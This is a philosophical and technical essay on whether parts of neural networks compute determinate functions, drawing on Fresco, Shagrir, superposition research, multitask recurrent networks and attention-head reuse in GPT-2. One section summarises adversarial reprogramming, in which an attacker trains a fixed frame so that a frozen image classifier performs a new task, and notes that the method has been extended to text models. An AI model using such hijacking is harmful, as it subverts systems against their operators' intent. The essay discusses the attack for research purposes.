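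One objection is that the example begs the question, because Fresco tailored each description to fit the function he wants. He admits the examples are tailor-made but defends them as biologically plausible. Another difficulty is that if the two subsystems produced the same signals from the same inputs, something else would have to explain why only the hamster searches when just one condition holds. Perhaps its motor system responds to a weaker signal. In that case, a difference inside the animal already selects the function, and the seeds outside explain why that difference evolved.

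Piccinini's immediate context for a hidden layer in a trained network would naturally include the layers before and after it. Fresco's wider context would also include how people use the network, although he says his account still needs an explanation of how it applies to artificial systems. Suppose two companies install the same network, which outputs 0, 1 or 2 according to how many of two warning signs a message contains. One company blocks messages that score at least 1, and the other blocks only messages that score 2. If the wider context determines the function, the network computes OR at the first company and AND at the second. This description is useful to someone studying the companies' filters, but a researcher could not discover it from the weights alone.

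### Represented content

Shagrir accepts that a gate such as G implements both AND and OR in a purely physical sense, but he draws a different conclusion from the robotic arm, again by appealing to what the gate's states represent. Mark Sprevak reaches a similar view by asking why an electrical gate and a hydraulic gate can compute the same function. Fresco reports that Sprevak thinks the two gates' inputs and outputs share no physical or functional properties that could explain this, so they must share what they represent. Another argument for the view is that computations help to explain how a system performs a task, such as recognising a face or finding food, and the task depends on content, so the computations must depend on content too.

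Some who reject the view question its first premise. Marcin Miłkowski, for example, objects that tasks are often only experimental effects, and that the real target of explanation is a capacity such as learning or depth vision. A more serious difficulty is that anyone who uses content to determine which computation a system performs must first settle what it takes for a physical state to represent something, and philosophers disagree about that. Fresco applies several theories to his rodents. The subsystem represents food on Ruth Millikan's liberal theory, but it need not on Kim Sterelny's stricter one, because it detects food through only one kind of cue.

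People assign content to a trained network's inputs and outputs, for example by deciding that an output of 1 means "spam", but they don't do this for hidden units. Saying that a unit represents whatever its activation correlates with doesn't settle whether Q computes AND or NAND, because the same correlation supports both readings. A probe doesn't settle it either, because the researcher chooses the labels when training it. To choose between the two, an account of content has to consider how later parts of the network use Q, and then the surrounding mechanisms largely determine which function Q is assigned.

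### Purpose and the training objective

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* uses such purposes to settle what a system computes. Computing AND could help the imaginary plankton rise only in bright light, which is useful because food lies near the surface. Computing OR could help it move away in any light, which is useful when competitors crowd around it. If evolution has favoured both uses, the visual system's purpose is to compute both functions. On this account, purposes in the outside environment matter only when facts about the system itself, and its nearer purposes, don't settle what the system computes.

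This account makes computation depend on history. Suppose a plankton has evolved only the downstream mechanism that uses AND, and an exact copy of the OR mechanism appears in it by chance. The animal is now physically identical to one in which both mechanisms evolved, yet its visual system's only purpose is still to compute AND. The paper accepts this result and adds that the system could acquire the second purpose if the new mechanism kept contributing to the animal's survival. This position is consistent, but it means that no measurement of the two animals when the copy first appears could reveal the difference in what they compute.

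Training is somewhat like evolution. It favours weights that reduce the network's error, so a part's contribution to reducing error can explain why that part has the weights it does. Fresco suggests that learning by trial and error could give neural structures a purpose even though they don't reproduce. If so, the nearest thing a trained network has to a purpose is its training objective, the measure of error that training reduces. The dependence on history is also less of a problem here than for plankton, because developers usually have records of how they trained a network. The account would still treat a trained network differently from an untrained one that happened to have the same weights.

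The larger problem is that an objective usually measures only the network's final outputs. In the toy network, it would compare one output unit with AND and the other with XOR, and would not evaluate P or Q directly. If training had produced a threshold unit, R, instead of Q, with R outputting 0 when both digits are 1 and 1 otherwise, the AND unit could compute 1 − R and the XOR unit could compute P + 2R − 2. The outputs, and therefore the error, would be the same. So the objective doesn't favor a hidden unit that is 1 when both digits are 1 over one that is 0 in that case. It also doesn't settle whether to call Q's function AND or NAND.

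A language model is trained to predict the next token, an objective even further removed from a claim about what one layer does. Someone who says that a layer determines whether a sentence's subject is plural can argue that this helps the model predict verbs, and that training strengthened the layer's weights for that reason. Such indirect purposes are normal in biology, where the heart beats to move blood, which carries oxygen to the cells. But experiments would have to show that the layer does help in this way, because a model trained on the same objective could predict verbs in many other ways.

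The purpose account does distinguish having the purpose of computing a function from actually computing it, which matters for trained networks. *Teleofunction* describes plankton that move to a new environment where nothing uses the output of their visual system. The system keeps the purpose of computing AND, at least for a time, but no longer computes it. Similarly, if developers train a network further on a new task, its later layers may stop using a signal that an earlier layer still produces. The original objective would explain why the signal is there, and a probe might still detect it, but neither would show that the network now uses it.

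### Determinacy relative to a scheme

Curtis-Trudel holds that computation is determinate relative to a scheme, and so does not have to choose between content, purpose and context. On this view, the claim that a layer of a trained network computes AND is incomplete until the researcher supplies the scheme. Méloux and colleagues already make a similar demand by requiring explanations to include a mapping from activations to values.

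The weakness of this answer is that schemes are easy to produce. Relative to one scheme, for example, P and Q determinately yield OR, which nothing in the toy network uses. Specifying a scheme makes a claim precise but does not by itself make it relevant to the network's behaviour. To explain that behaviour, a researcher has to find a scheme that matches how some later part of the network responds to the layer. In an artificial network, the researcher can test this by changing the layer's activations and observing what that part does.

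## Four ways in which one layer can serve several readers

A researcher may find that one later part of a network responds to a layer as if it computed AND, while another responds as if it computed OR. There are at least four possible explanations:

- **Relabelling:** the two parts use opposite codes for true and false.
- **Regrouping:** they draw the line between 0 and 1 at different activations.
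- **Separate readout:** they use different units in the layer, or different combinations of units.
- **Context-dependent use:** the layer computes AND at some times and OR at others, because a further input has changed.

Relabelling a unit from AND to OR is multiple specifiability in the strict sense of Definition 3. Regrouping also meets that definition when the same boundary applies to inputs and outputs, as in Shagrir's three-state system. The main example of regrouping below is a partial case because it moves the boundary only at the output. Separate readout and context-dependent use are easy to mistake for multiple specifiability. The examples below all use two digits, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1.

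### Relabelling

A threshold unit, A, receives inputs x₁ and x₂ from two earlier units. All three units either fire or stay silent, and A fires exactly when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5.

| Input units | Unit A | If firing means 1 | If silence means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| silent, silent | silent | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| silent, firing | silent | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| firing, silent | silent | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
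| firing, firing | firing | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

This is gate G again, with firing in place of high voltage.

Two readers can use these descriptions at the same time. Suppose each input unit fires when someone has typed its password correctly. One reader unlocks a door when A fires, which happens when both passwords are correct. Another sounds an alarm when A is silent, which happens when at least one password is wrong. AND describes what A does for the door, and OR describes what it does for the alarm if we read silence as "wrong" at the inputs and as "sound the alarm" at the output.

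### Why a reader alone cannot turn AND into OR

It might seem that the alarm selects OR simply by responding to silence. But if a correct password still counts as 1, the alarm sounds unless both inputs are 1, which is NAND. To get OR, one must also count a wrong password as 1. The four combinations of codes give four functions:

| | Firing means 1 at the output | Silence means 1 at the output |
|---|---|---|
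| **Firing means 1 at the inputs** | AND | NAND |
| **Silence means 1 at the inputs** | NOR | OR |

Fresco and colleagues require consistent labelling, which leaves only AND and OR. Without this requirement, every gate would be multiply specifiable, because reversing the output code always produces the opposite function. If each of A's three connections could have its own code, A would compute eight of the 16 two-input functions, including "x₁ and not x₂".

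The two robotic arms that Shagrir describes follow the same rule, since one arrangement reverses the other's voltage code at both the sensors and the arm. If an engineer changed only the arm in the OR arrangement, so that a low voltage moved it, the arm would move when neither sensor was pressed, which is NOR rather than AND.

A's activation also leaves out information that no choice of labels can restore. A is silent for both (0, 0) and (0, 1), so a reader that receives only A's activation must respond to both in the same way. OR requires different responses, so no reader, however complex, can determine from A alone whether at least one password is correct. To use A for that purpose, an engineer would have to make the input units fire for wrong passwords. A would then be silent whenever at least one password was correct.

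This limits how useful multiple specifiability is. Under the Massive Multiple Specifiability hypothesis, several mechanisms can use different functions of one structure at the same time. But if the functions differ only in their labels, the mechanisms all receive the same information. The door and the alarm both depend on whether the two passwords are correct, and the alarm needs only to invert the signal that opens the door. Sharing A saves one unit, but taking turns could save more, because the inputs could then carry different facts at different times.

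In artificial networks, it is easy to change how a code is written and how it is read at the same time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could apply a random linear transformation to a model's word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words) and apply its inverse to the weights that follow. The numbers inside the model would be completely different, but it would behave identically. This is the reverse of relabelling, where the activations stay the same and the description changes. A model's behaviour therefore doesn't reveal which code it uses internally, because the output depends only on the match between the weights that write the code and the weights that read it.

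### Two true descriptions of one sum

The adding and multiplying box also involves relabelling, and again two readers can use both descriptions at once. The example depends on the rule that

log(uv) = log u + log v

Suppose a sample of bacteria doubles twice in the morning and three times in the afternoon. A unit receives 2 and 3 and outputs their sum, 5. One reader multiplies this by the 20 minutes that each doubling takes and gets 100 minutes of growth. Another raises 2 to the power of 5 and gets 32, the factor by which the sample has grown.

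For the reader that calculates the time, the unit has added two numbers of doublings, 2 and 3. For the reader that calculates the size, it has multiplied two growth factors, 4 and 8, and represented the result by its logarithm. Both descriptions are correct. They use different codes for the inputs, but nothing earlier in the network has to change, because "doubled twice" and "four times as large" describe the same fact.

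The input and output codes must still change together. If the inputs count as 4 and 8 but the output counts as 5, the unit computes the logarithm of a product, which is neither addition nor multiplication. This mixed description corresponds to NAND in the alarm example.

Fresco and colleagues thought that two mechanisms might use the locust's merge zone in this way at the same time. The bacteria example shows that the idea is coherent but limited, since anyone who knows the number of doublings can work out the growth factor, and vice versa.

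### Regrouping

Readers can get different information from a unit that does not apply a threshold itself. Two readers of unit P in the toy network, for example, might apply different cut-offs:

| Digits | P | Reader with cut-off 0.5 | Reader with cut-off 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Unlike A's activation, P's still distinguishes one 1 from none. The readers can therefore get both OR and AND of the same digits in the same code, which was impossible with A.

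This resembles Shagrir's three-state system, but there the middle voltage can occur at the inputs as well as the output, so moving the boundary regroups both. P's digits have only two values, and only its output is regrouped. If someone applied the cut-off of 1.5 to the inputs too, an input of 1 would count as 0, and all four pairs of digits would become (0, 0). The result would not be a function, because the output would be 0 for three of the pairs and 1 for the fourth.

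The AND description therefore works only if an activation of 1 counts as 1 at the input and as 0 at the output. This is inconsistent on a strict reading of Definition 3, and P's only second function is then the one any OR gate has, which comes from exchanging 0 and 1 throughout. A looser reading would let each unit have its own boundary. This seems reasonable for neural networks, where an activation of 1 need not mean the same thing in every unit. But the units would have to differ only in where the boundary lies, because if they could also differ in which side counts as 1, every gate would qualify again. So P is best regarded as a partial case.

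Shagrir's system meets the stricter standard, and so does a device that Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe. Its output voltage is the product of its two input voltages, each of which lies in one of three ranges: 0 to 0.2, 0.4 to 0.5, or 0.8 to 0.9 volts. Someone with a precise voltmeter can describe it as multiplying. If voltages above 0.5 count as 1 and all others as 0, at both the inputs and the output, it computes AND, because only two inputs from the top range give a product above 0.5. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 then turns AND into OR, and taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so a single device can combine regrouping with relabelling.

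### Separate readout

Readers that combine P with Q, the other unit in the toy network's first layer, get three functions, depending on the proportions:

| Digits | P | Q | P − Q (OR) | Q (AND) | P − 2Q (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A single labelling, in which each activation stands for its own number, is enough to describe what all three readers do, so this layer is not multiply specifiable three times over. The layer pairs the digits with two numbers, and each reader uses those numbers differently.

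A circuit that adds two bits has two output wires, one for the sum digit and one for the carry. The first gives XOR of the inputs and the second gives AND, and nobody concludes that the circuit's function is indeterminate. Similarly, "this layer computes AND" and "this layer computes XOR" can both be true of a layer in a network without any indeterminacy, because they concern different directions in its activations. A direction is a particular set of proportions in which a reader combines the units.

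Two units are enough for three readers only because XOR equals OR minus AND. A language model has to represent far more properties than its layers have units, and most of those properties are not sums or differences of one another.

### Superposition

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. In the simplest account, each feature has a direction, and the layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. A unit in the next layer can then pick out a feature if the unit's weights match the feature's direction.

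A layer with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles. Further directions must overlap with these, so a reader of one feature also picks up a little of the others. This is called interference.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and a ReLU can filter out small amounts of interference.

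Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, give an example with a single activation, h = x₁ − x₂. One reader tries to recover x₁ with ReLU(h), and the other tries to recover x₂ with ReLU(−h):

| Digits | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both readers are right except when both digits are 1. If each digit is 1 with probability p, independently of the other, this happens with probability p². The share of a digit's variance that its reader accounts for is

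R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

For p = 0.05, the readers fail on one input in 400 and R² is about 0.95. A linear reader, which has no ReLU, never reaches an R² above 0.5, however rare the 1s are. Whether this activation carries two digits therefore depends on the kind of reader.

Strictly, ReLU(h) computes "x₁ and not x₂", which matches x₁ in three of the table's four rows. A researcher whose data never included the fourth row, where both inputs are 1, could not tell the two descriptions apart. This would be underdetermination, and testing the missing input would resolve it.

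The kind of reader matters even more in larger layers. According to theoretical results that Shi and colleagues review, a single linear map that recovers every combination of k active features needs a layer whose width grows almost as fast as the square of k. Methods that search for the smallest set of features that could explain the activations need a width that grows in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. A linear probe may therefore miss a feature that another reader could recover.

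Superposition is separate readout on a large scale, so it isn't multiple specifiability either. The readers use different directions in one set of activations, without having to reverse or regroup the code. But the directions are not independent, so removing one feature can damage others. The same thing happened in the toy network, where setting Q to zero to remove AND also spoiled XOR.

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, are another common source of confusion. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affects behaviour associated with more than one of these concepts. In a layer where features are directions, such a neuron computes one weighted sum of the features, though one might describe it as computing several functions. Readers separate the features by combining the neuron with other units.

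A polysemantic unit does not have to involve superposition either. Shi and colleagues describe two features, each with its own unit. Rotating the feature directions by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles, so a reader can still recover each feature exactly by rescaling the sum of the two units for one and their difference for the other.

### Context-dependent use

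Now add a third input, c, to a threshold unit, M, which fires when x₁ + x₂ + c exceeds 1.5:

| Digits | Output when c = 0 | Output when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the same weights, M computes AND when c is 0 and OR when c is 1. In a language model, c might be a signal that depends on an instruction earlier in the prompt. On any one input, every reader of M receives the result of the same function, so readers cannot get both AND and OR.

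M seems to switch between AND and OR because the description leaves out c. With c included, M computes one function, the majority of its three inputs, which is the carry function of a full adder. Majority is self-dual, so M is not multiply specifiable by relabelling.

General-purpose computers take the same idea much further. Fresco and colleagues mention Alan Turing's proof that a circuit made only of NAND gates can act as a universal machine with limited storage. Such a circuit can compute any Boolean function that fits in that storage, because the program is one of its inputs. When they calculate how common multiple specifiability is, they exclude these circuits and count only those that compute one function and its dual.

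Researchers who mistake context-dependent use for indeterminacy could end an investigation too early. If one team tests M only with c = 0 and another only with c = 1, they will report different functions, even though each has a complete table for the two digits. The remedy is to find c and vary it. Finding c may be difficult in a large model, where it could be any of a great many signals, but evidence can in principle settle the question.

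Tests of inputs and outputs may still not reveal how the switch works. An engineer could build a device around the earlier unit A that gives the same final output as M for every combination of the digits and c. Extra parts would invert both of A's inputs and its output when c was 1, and do nothing when c was 0. The mechanisms around A really would alternate between its two labellings, as Fresco and colleagues imagine for the brain. The device and M would differ only in their internal activations. With digits 0, 0 and c = 1, for example, A fires because both of its inputs are now 1, whereas M does not fire.

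### Does the reader do the computing?

One might object that the extra function belongs to the reader, since P only adds two digits and the readers turn the sum into OR or AND. A sufficiently powerful reader could compute almost anything from a layer that only copied the network's input, and it would be absurd to credit the layer with the result.

One way to assess this objection is to check what the same kind of reader could compute without the layer. A threshold unit connected directly to the digits can compute AND or OR, so the objection is quite strong for P. It is weaker for P and Q together. No single threshold unit can compute XOR from the digits, but one can compute it from P − 2Q, so the layer must have done part of the computation. The comparison is fair only if the reader stays the same, because a reader with its own hidden layer could compute XOR directly from the digits.

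Even for P, the reader does only part of the computation. It receives one number, so it cannot combine the two digits. The same is true of the bacteria. The unit combines the growth factors 4 and 8 by adding their base-2 logarithms, and the reader, which receives only the sum, 5, raises 2 to that power. It is most accurate to say that the layer and the reader compute the function together, and to specify what each contributes.

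The objection does not apply to relabelling or context-dependent use, because A applies its threshold before the door or the alarm receives anything, and M outputs a fully computed AND or OR.

A layer can also hold a result that it did not compute. In a theoretical result that Shi and colleagues discuss, the number of dimensions a layer needs is proportional only to the logarithm of the number of yes-or-no features it represents. Computing the features is much more restricted. For the family of tasks in question, and with limits on depth and parameters, m units can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features. Showing that a reader can extract AND from a layer therefore does not show that the layer computed it, since an earlier layer may have done so.

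Engineers who want to change a model need to know how the work is divided between P and its readers. Disconnecting the reader with the 0.5 cut-off removes OR and leaves AND intact, while disabling P removes both. If the reader is a probe, disconnecting it changes nothing in the network. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the claim that a feature is readable as weaker than the claim that the network uses it. Supporting the stronger claim requires changing the feature and observing the expected change in behaviour.

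## Experiments on trained networks that serve several readers

It is easy to see which of the four cases applies to hand-built units such as A, P and M. In a trained network, researchers have to find out by experiment, usually by changing an input or disabling a part and checking which tasks suffer. Most of the experiments below had other aims, such as improving security or understanding memory, but in each one a single set of weights serves several tasks.

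### Reprogramming an image classifier

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, asked whether an attacker could make a network perform a new task without changing its weights. They used six networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures.

One new task was counting white squares in a picture. Each picture measured 36 × 36 pixels and contained between one and ten squares. The researchers placed it in the centre of a 299 × 299 image and filled the rest with a frame of coloured pixels, which was the same for every picture. They also used the first ten ImageNet categories to stand for the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. They then trained the frame, without changing the network, until the network's answers matched the number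 of squares.

They repeated this with handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). Both tasks have ten possible answers, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Task | Networks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Counting squares | trained | 97.6% to 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits | trained | 95.0% to 97.5% |
| Handwritten digits, pixels shuffled | trained | 96.8% to 97.2% |
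| Small photographs | trained | 58.6% to 69.1% |
| Handwritten digits | random weights | 10.3% to 45.4% for five networks, 93.3% for the sixth |

The frame and the new list of meanings are the closest artificial match to the upstream and downstream mechanisms that Fresco and colleagues describe. Neither does the counting, because the frame is the same for every picture and so cannot contain the answer, and the list only renames ten categories. But the frame does contain a lot of learned information, since training could adjust about 264,000 colour values in it.

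How can a constant frame change what a network computes? Elsayed and colleagues note that it has the same effect as changing the biases in the first layer. The toy network shows why this can be enough. Suppose P and Q receive a third input, c, which plays the part of the frame:

P = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + c)

Q = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + c − 1)

| Digits | P − 2Q when c = −1 | P − 2Q when c = 0 | P − 2Q when c = 1 |
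|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If outputs above 0.5 count as 1, the same weights compute AND, XOR or NOR, depending on c. Someone who also reversed the meaning of the output could turn NOR into OR, much as the researchers gave "ostrich" a new meaning.

This works only because of the ReLU. Without it, P − 2Q would equal 2 − x₁ − x₂ − c. Changing c would shift every output by the same amount, but the output would still fall as the number of 1s rose, so the network could compute neither AND nor XOR. Elsayed and colleagues make the same argument about linear models. A fixed frame can shift such a model's output towards one answer, but it cannot change the weights the model applies to the rest of the image.

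Reprogramming is therefore context-dependent use combined with a new code for the output. Relabelling gave two descriptions of the same four rows in unit A's table, whereas in reprogramming, ordinary photographs and framed squares are different rows in one table, and the network computes a single function from images to categories. No single input serves both tasks. If the network outputs "ostrich" for a framed picture of ten squares, the count is right but the image is misclassified, because it contains no ostrich.

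It is more informative to say that the network and the frame together count squares than to say that the network computed counting all along. One could say the latter, since the relevant rows were in the network's table before anyone found the frame, but in that sense a general-purpose computer already computes every function someone could program it to compute.

### What training contributes to reprogramming

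In five of the six networks, accuracy was much lower with random weights than with weights trained on photographs. This suggests that training on photographs gives a network something that helps a frame reprogram it. If a frame could reprogram any network equally well, we could learn little from its success about what the original training had produced.

The sixth network makes this harder to interpret, because it reached 93.3% with random weights. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the other random networks may have failed for a simple reason, such as badly scaled weights. They also could not tell whether no good frame existed for these networks or the training procedure had failed to find one.

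Shuffling the pixels of the handwritten digits hardly changed accuracy, which rules out the explanation that reprogramming works because the digits resemble photographs. The frame doesn't seem to depend on the new pictures having the shapes and edges of ordinary images.

*Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) extended the method to text. An attacker cannot add a frame of numbers to words, so has to learn a way of transforming them. Other researchers used networks trained on ImageNet to classify DNA sequences.

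Explaining why the method works has taken longer. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) summarises an analysis based on input gradients, which measure how the network's output responds to small changes in each pixel. Success depends on the size of the average gradient, which is larger when the gradients for different inputs point in similar directions and when the inputs have more dimensions. It makes sense that similar directions help, because a single frame has to work for every picture, and this is easier if the same pixel changes help with many of them.

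But *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) still described when and why reprogramming is possible as "largely a mystery", and treated the question of random weights as central. An explanation based on gradients also doesn't show which internal parts do the counting, or whether they do the same thing when the network classifies photographs.

### Recurrent networks that learn 15 tasks

Researchers have examined internal reuse more closely in small recurrent networks. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained single networks, typically with 128 or 256 units, on 15 tasks like those neuroscientists give to people and animals. In a task called MemoryPro, the network receives a direction on a circle, stores it after the signal disappears, and then responds in the same direction. In MemoryAnti, it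 responds in the opposite direction.

Leaving out random noise, the network's activity h changes over time according to

τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W_rec h + W_in u + b)

Here τ sets the speed of change, σ is the activation function, W_rec contains the weights between the units, W_in contains the weights from the inputs u, and b contains the biases. The inputs include a rule signal that indicates the current task. This signal stays the same throughout a trial, so it adds a constant to what each unit receives, as the frame did in the image classifiers.

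To see what the tasks had in common, the researchers looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. A fixed point is an attractor if activity returns to it after a small disturbance. A ring of fixed points can store a direction, because activity settles at one point on the ring and stays there.

The researchers then blended the rule signals of two tasks, shifting the mixture from one task to the other in steps of 5%, and tracked the fixed points. If the fixed points moved smoothly, the researchers concluded that both tasks used the same structure. A sudden jump suggested separate structures, although the researchers acknowledge that a different way of blending the signals might have avoided it.

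The network used the same ring for MemoryPro and MemoryAnti. The rule signal affected where activity went while the stimulus was present, and from then on the network stored the response direction on the ring in both tasks.

The network's output uses the same code for the ring in both tasks, with each position standing for the direction of the response, so the ring is not an example of relabelling. Working out the stimulus from the ring would require a different code for each task, because a stimulus at 90 degrees leads to the 90-degree position in MemoryPro and to the 270-degree position in MemoryAnti. But even changing the code would not produce a second function. The ring pairs each direction with the same direction a little later, and this remains true if every label moves by 180 degrees, just as negation remains negation if the labels for true and false are swapped.

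The output units receive the network's activity throughout the trial, yet the network does not respond while it is storing the direction. In a network trained only on MemoryPro, Driscoll and colleagues found that the ring at first lay in directions in activity space that did not affect the output. When the signal to wait switched off, the ring rotated into directions that affected it. In this form of context-dependent use, the output weights stay fixed and the signal controls whether the stored direction reaches the output.

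### Two tasks that are duals

Two of the 15 tasks are close to logic gates. In both, the network receives two directions, one after the other, each in one of two halves of the circle. It should respond in ReactCategoryPro if both directions are in the same half, and in ReactCategoryAnti if they are in different halves.

If one half counts as 0 and the other as 1, ReactCategoryAnti requires XOR and ReactCategoryPro requires its dual. Exchanging 0 and 1 at both inputs leaves XOR unchanged, so reversing the output alone turns it into its dual. A network could therefore make a single comparison and reverse the result for one of the tasks, so this would be a good place to look for relabelling.

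The shared structures that Driscoll and colleagues describe come earlier in the trial. In both tasks, the network stored the category of the first direction in the same two attractors and used the same fixed points to move activity away from the boundary between the categories. Storing a category is one function, and the two tasks use the result differently. To establish relabelling, researchers would have to find that the network made the same comparison in both tasks and changed only the code for its result.

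### Damage and new tasks

Driscoll and colleagues also wanted to explain an earlier finding that disabling one group of units in networks of this kind could impair several related tasks while leaving the others intact.

They disabled groups of units by setting their outputs to zero. One such group mattered only for tasks with a delayed response. Without it, the fixed points hardly changed while the stimulus was present, but the ring no longer rotated properly when the network was supposed to respond. This happened in both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti. It is better evidence that one function has several uses than a list of shared units would be, because it identifies the step that both tasks lost. Disabling another group disrupted MemoryAnti but barely changed the fixed points in MemoryPro.

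The boundaries between groups were partly arbitrary, and the researchers combined neighbouring groups for two of the experiments. With an activation function that allowed only positive values, shared structures tended to occupy separate groups of units. With one that also allowed negative values, similar structures were present but spread across the units, so disabling individual units would not isolate them as well.

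Three tasks had at least one stage that didn't group with any stage of the other tasks, so not everything was shared. One of these tasks required an immediate response in the opposite direction, and the other two required the network to judge whether two stimuli matched. Blending the signals for some other pairs of tasks also produced sudden jumps between fixed points.

Fresco and colleagues suggested that sharing would save a brain from growing new structures. Scarcity does not seem to explain the sharing here, because it also occurred in networks nearly ten times larger and without noise. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that it happens because the tasks have common components, though they add that the training method may also play a part.

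In a further experiment, they trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, froze all the existing weights, and then trained only the weights from a new rule signal, one for each unit. The networks still learned MemoryAnti. This worked about as well when the earlier training had included only two tasks, one that required an opposite response and one that required memory. Networks without earlier training on opposite responses learned slowly and unreliably, and networks with no earlier training did even worse or failed.

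This resembles reprogramming an image classifier, since in both cases a constant input gives frozen weights a new task. Here the researchers could also see that, in networks with suitable earlier training, MemoryAnti reused the existing fixed points for opposite responses and for memory. Reprogramming usually works badly with random weights, and the experiment suggests a possible reason. A constant input may recruit useful structures more easily than it can create them, though nobody has shown that this happens in the image classifiers.

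*Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* includes the same 15 tasks in a set of simulated data for testing methods of analysing neural activity. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* studies whether brains also reuse components, using two monkeys trained to switch between three related tasks. Finding the same patterns of activity in several tasks would be evidence of reuse in the brain, but it would not by itself support the Massive Multiple Specifiability hypothesis.

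### Attention heads that serve two tasks

The question arises on a larger scale in language models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares how GPT2-Medium, an early OpenAI model, performs two tasks. In the first, the model reads a text that mentions Matthew and Robert and then continues "Robert gave a ring to", and it should predict "Matthew". In the second, called Colored Objects, the text describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil.

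To find the attention heads that mattered, the researchers ran the model on pairs of similar prompts with different answers. They copied a head's output from one run into the other, and allowed only selected later parts of the model to respond to the change. Working backwards from the model's prediction, they arrived at similar steps for both tasks:

| Step | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads detect that "Robert" is repeated | Heads detect that "pencil" is repeated |
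| 2 | Inhibition heads steer later heads away from "Robert" | Content gatherer heads steer later heads towards the pencil's colour |
| 3 | Mover heads copy "Matthew" | Mover heads copy "blue" |

Among the most important 2% of heads at each step, the two circuits had 25 out of 32 in common, or 78%.

The mover heads are the clearest case of one function with several uses. Each makes the model more likely to predict whichever word the head attends to, whether a name or a colour. Calling a head a "name copier" in one task and a "colour copier" in the other would not make it multiply specifiable, because it follows the same rule in both.

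The model uses the signal from the heads that detect repetition in opposite ways. It avoids a repeated name but uses a repeated object to find the answer. This is like the door and the alarm that used unit A, except that the code for the inputs stays the same. In both tasks, the signal means that a word has occurred before, and later heads respond to it differently, so this too is one function with two uses.

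The study may also contain an example of separate readout. A "negative mover" head makes the model less likely to predict the word the head attends to. In the names task, this head attends to "Robert" while the ordinary mover heads attend to "Matthew". Merullo and colleagues speculate that separate subspaces of the residual stream control the two kinds of head. In GPT2-Small, both kinds attend to the correct name, so only the larger model may have learned this separation.

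### Repairing one task with parts from another

GPT2-Medium always preferred the right name in the first task but gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time. It always chose one of the three colours in the question, so random guessing among them would have been right about 33% of the time. The inhibition heads were active during the colour task, but they attended to all three colours without favouring the wrong ones.

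Merullo and colleagues therefore forced three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, as the names task suggested they should. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

The researchers had to know the right answer to direct the heads to the wrong ones, which makes the rise in accuracy less impressive. This matters most for the negative mover head, which lowers the probability of any word it attends to. Changing that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, and that result provides little evidence about the rest of the circuit.

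Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. It also made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours and contribute about three times as much to the correct prediction, as expected from the analysis of the names task. This suggests that the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads works the same way for colours as for names, even though the model does not normally use it well in the colours task.

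### How far the reuse extends

A high overlap would mean little if every pair of tasks shared most of their heads, so Merullo and colleagues tested two more tasks. One required the model to complete a date range, such as a war lasting from 1732 to 17__, with a later year. Only three of the 18 components in this circuit also belonged to the names circuit, and four to the colours circuit. The other task was to name a country's capital. Its circuit shared four of its seven mover heads with both original tasks, but only a quarter of its components overall.

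The capitals task shows that tasks can end the same way after very different earlier steps. To name the capital of France, the model needs information that isn't in the text, and early MLP blocks do much of the processing. Yet some of the same heads bring the answer to the final position. A shared head near the end of a circuit may therefore mean only that both tasks finish by copying something.

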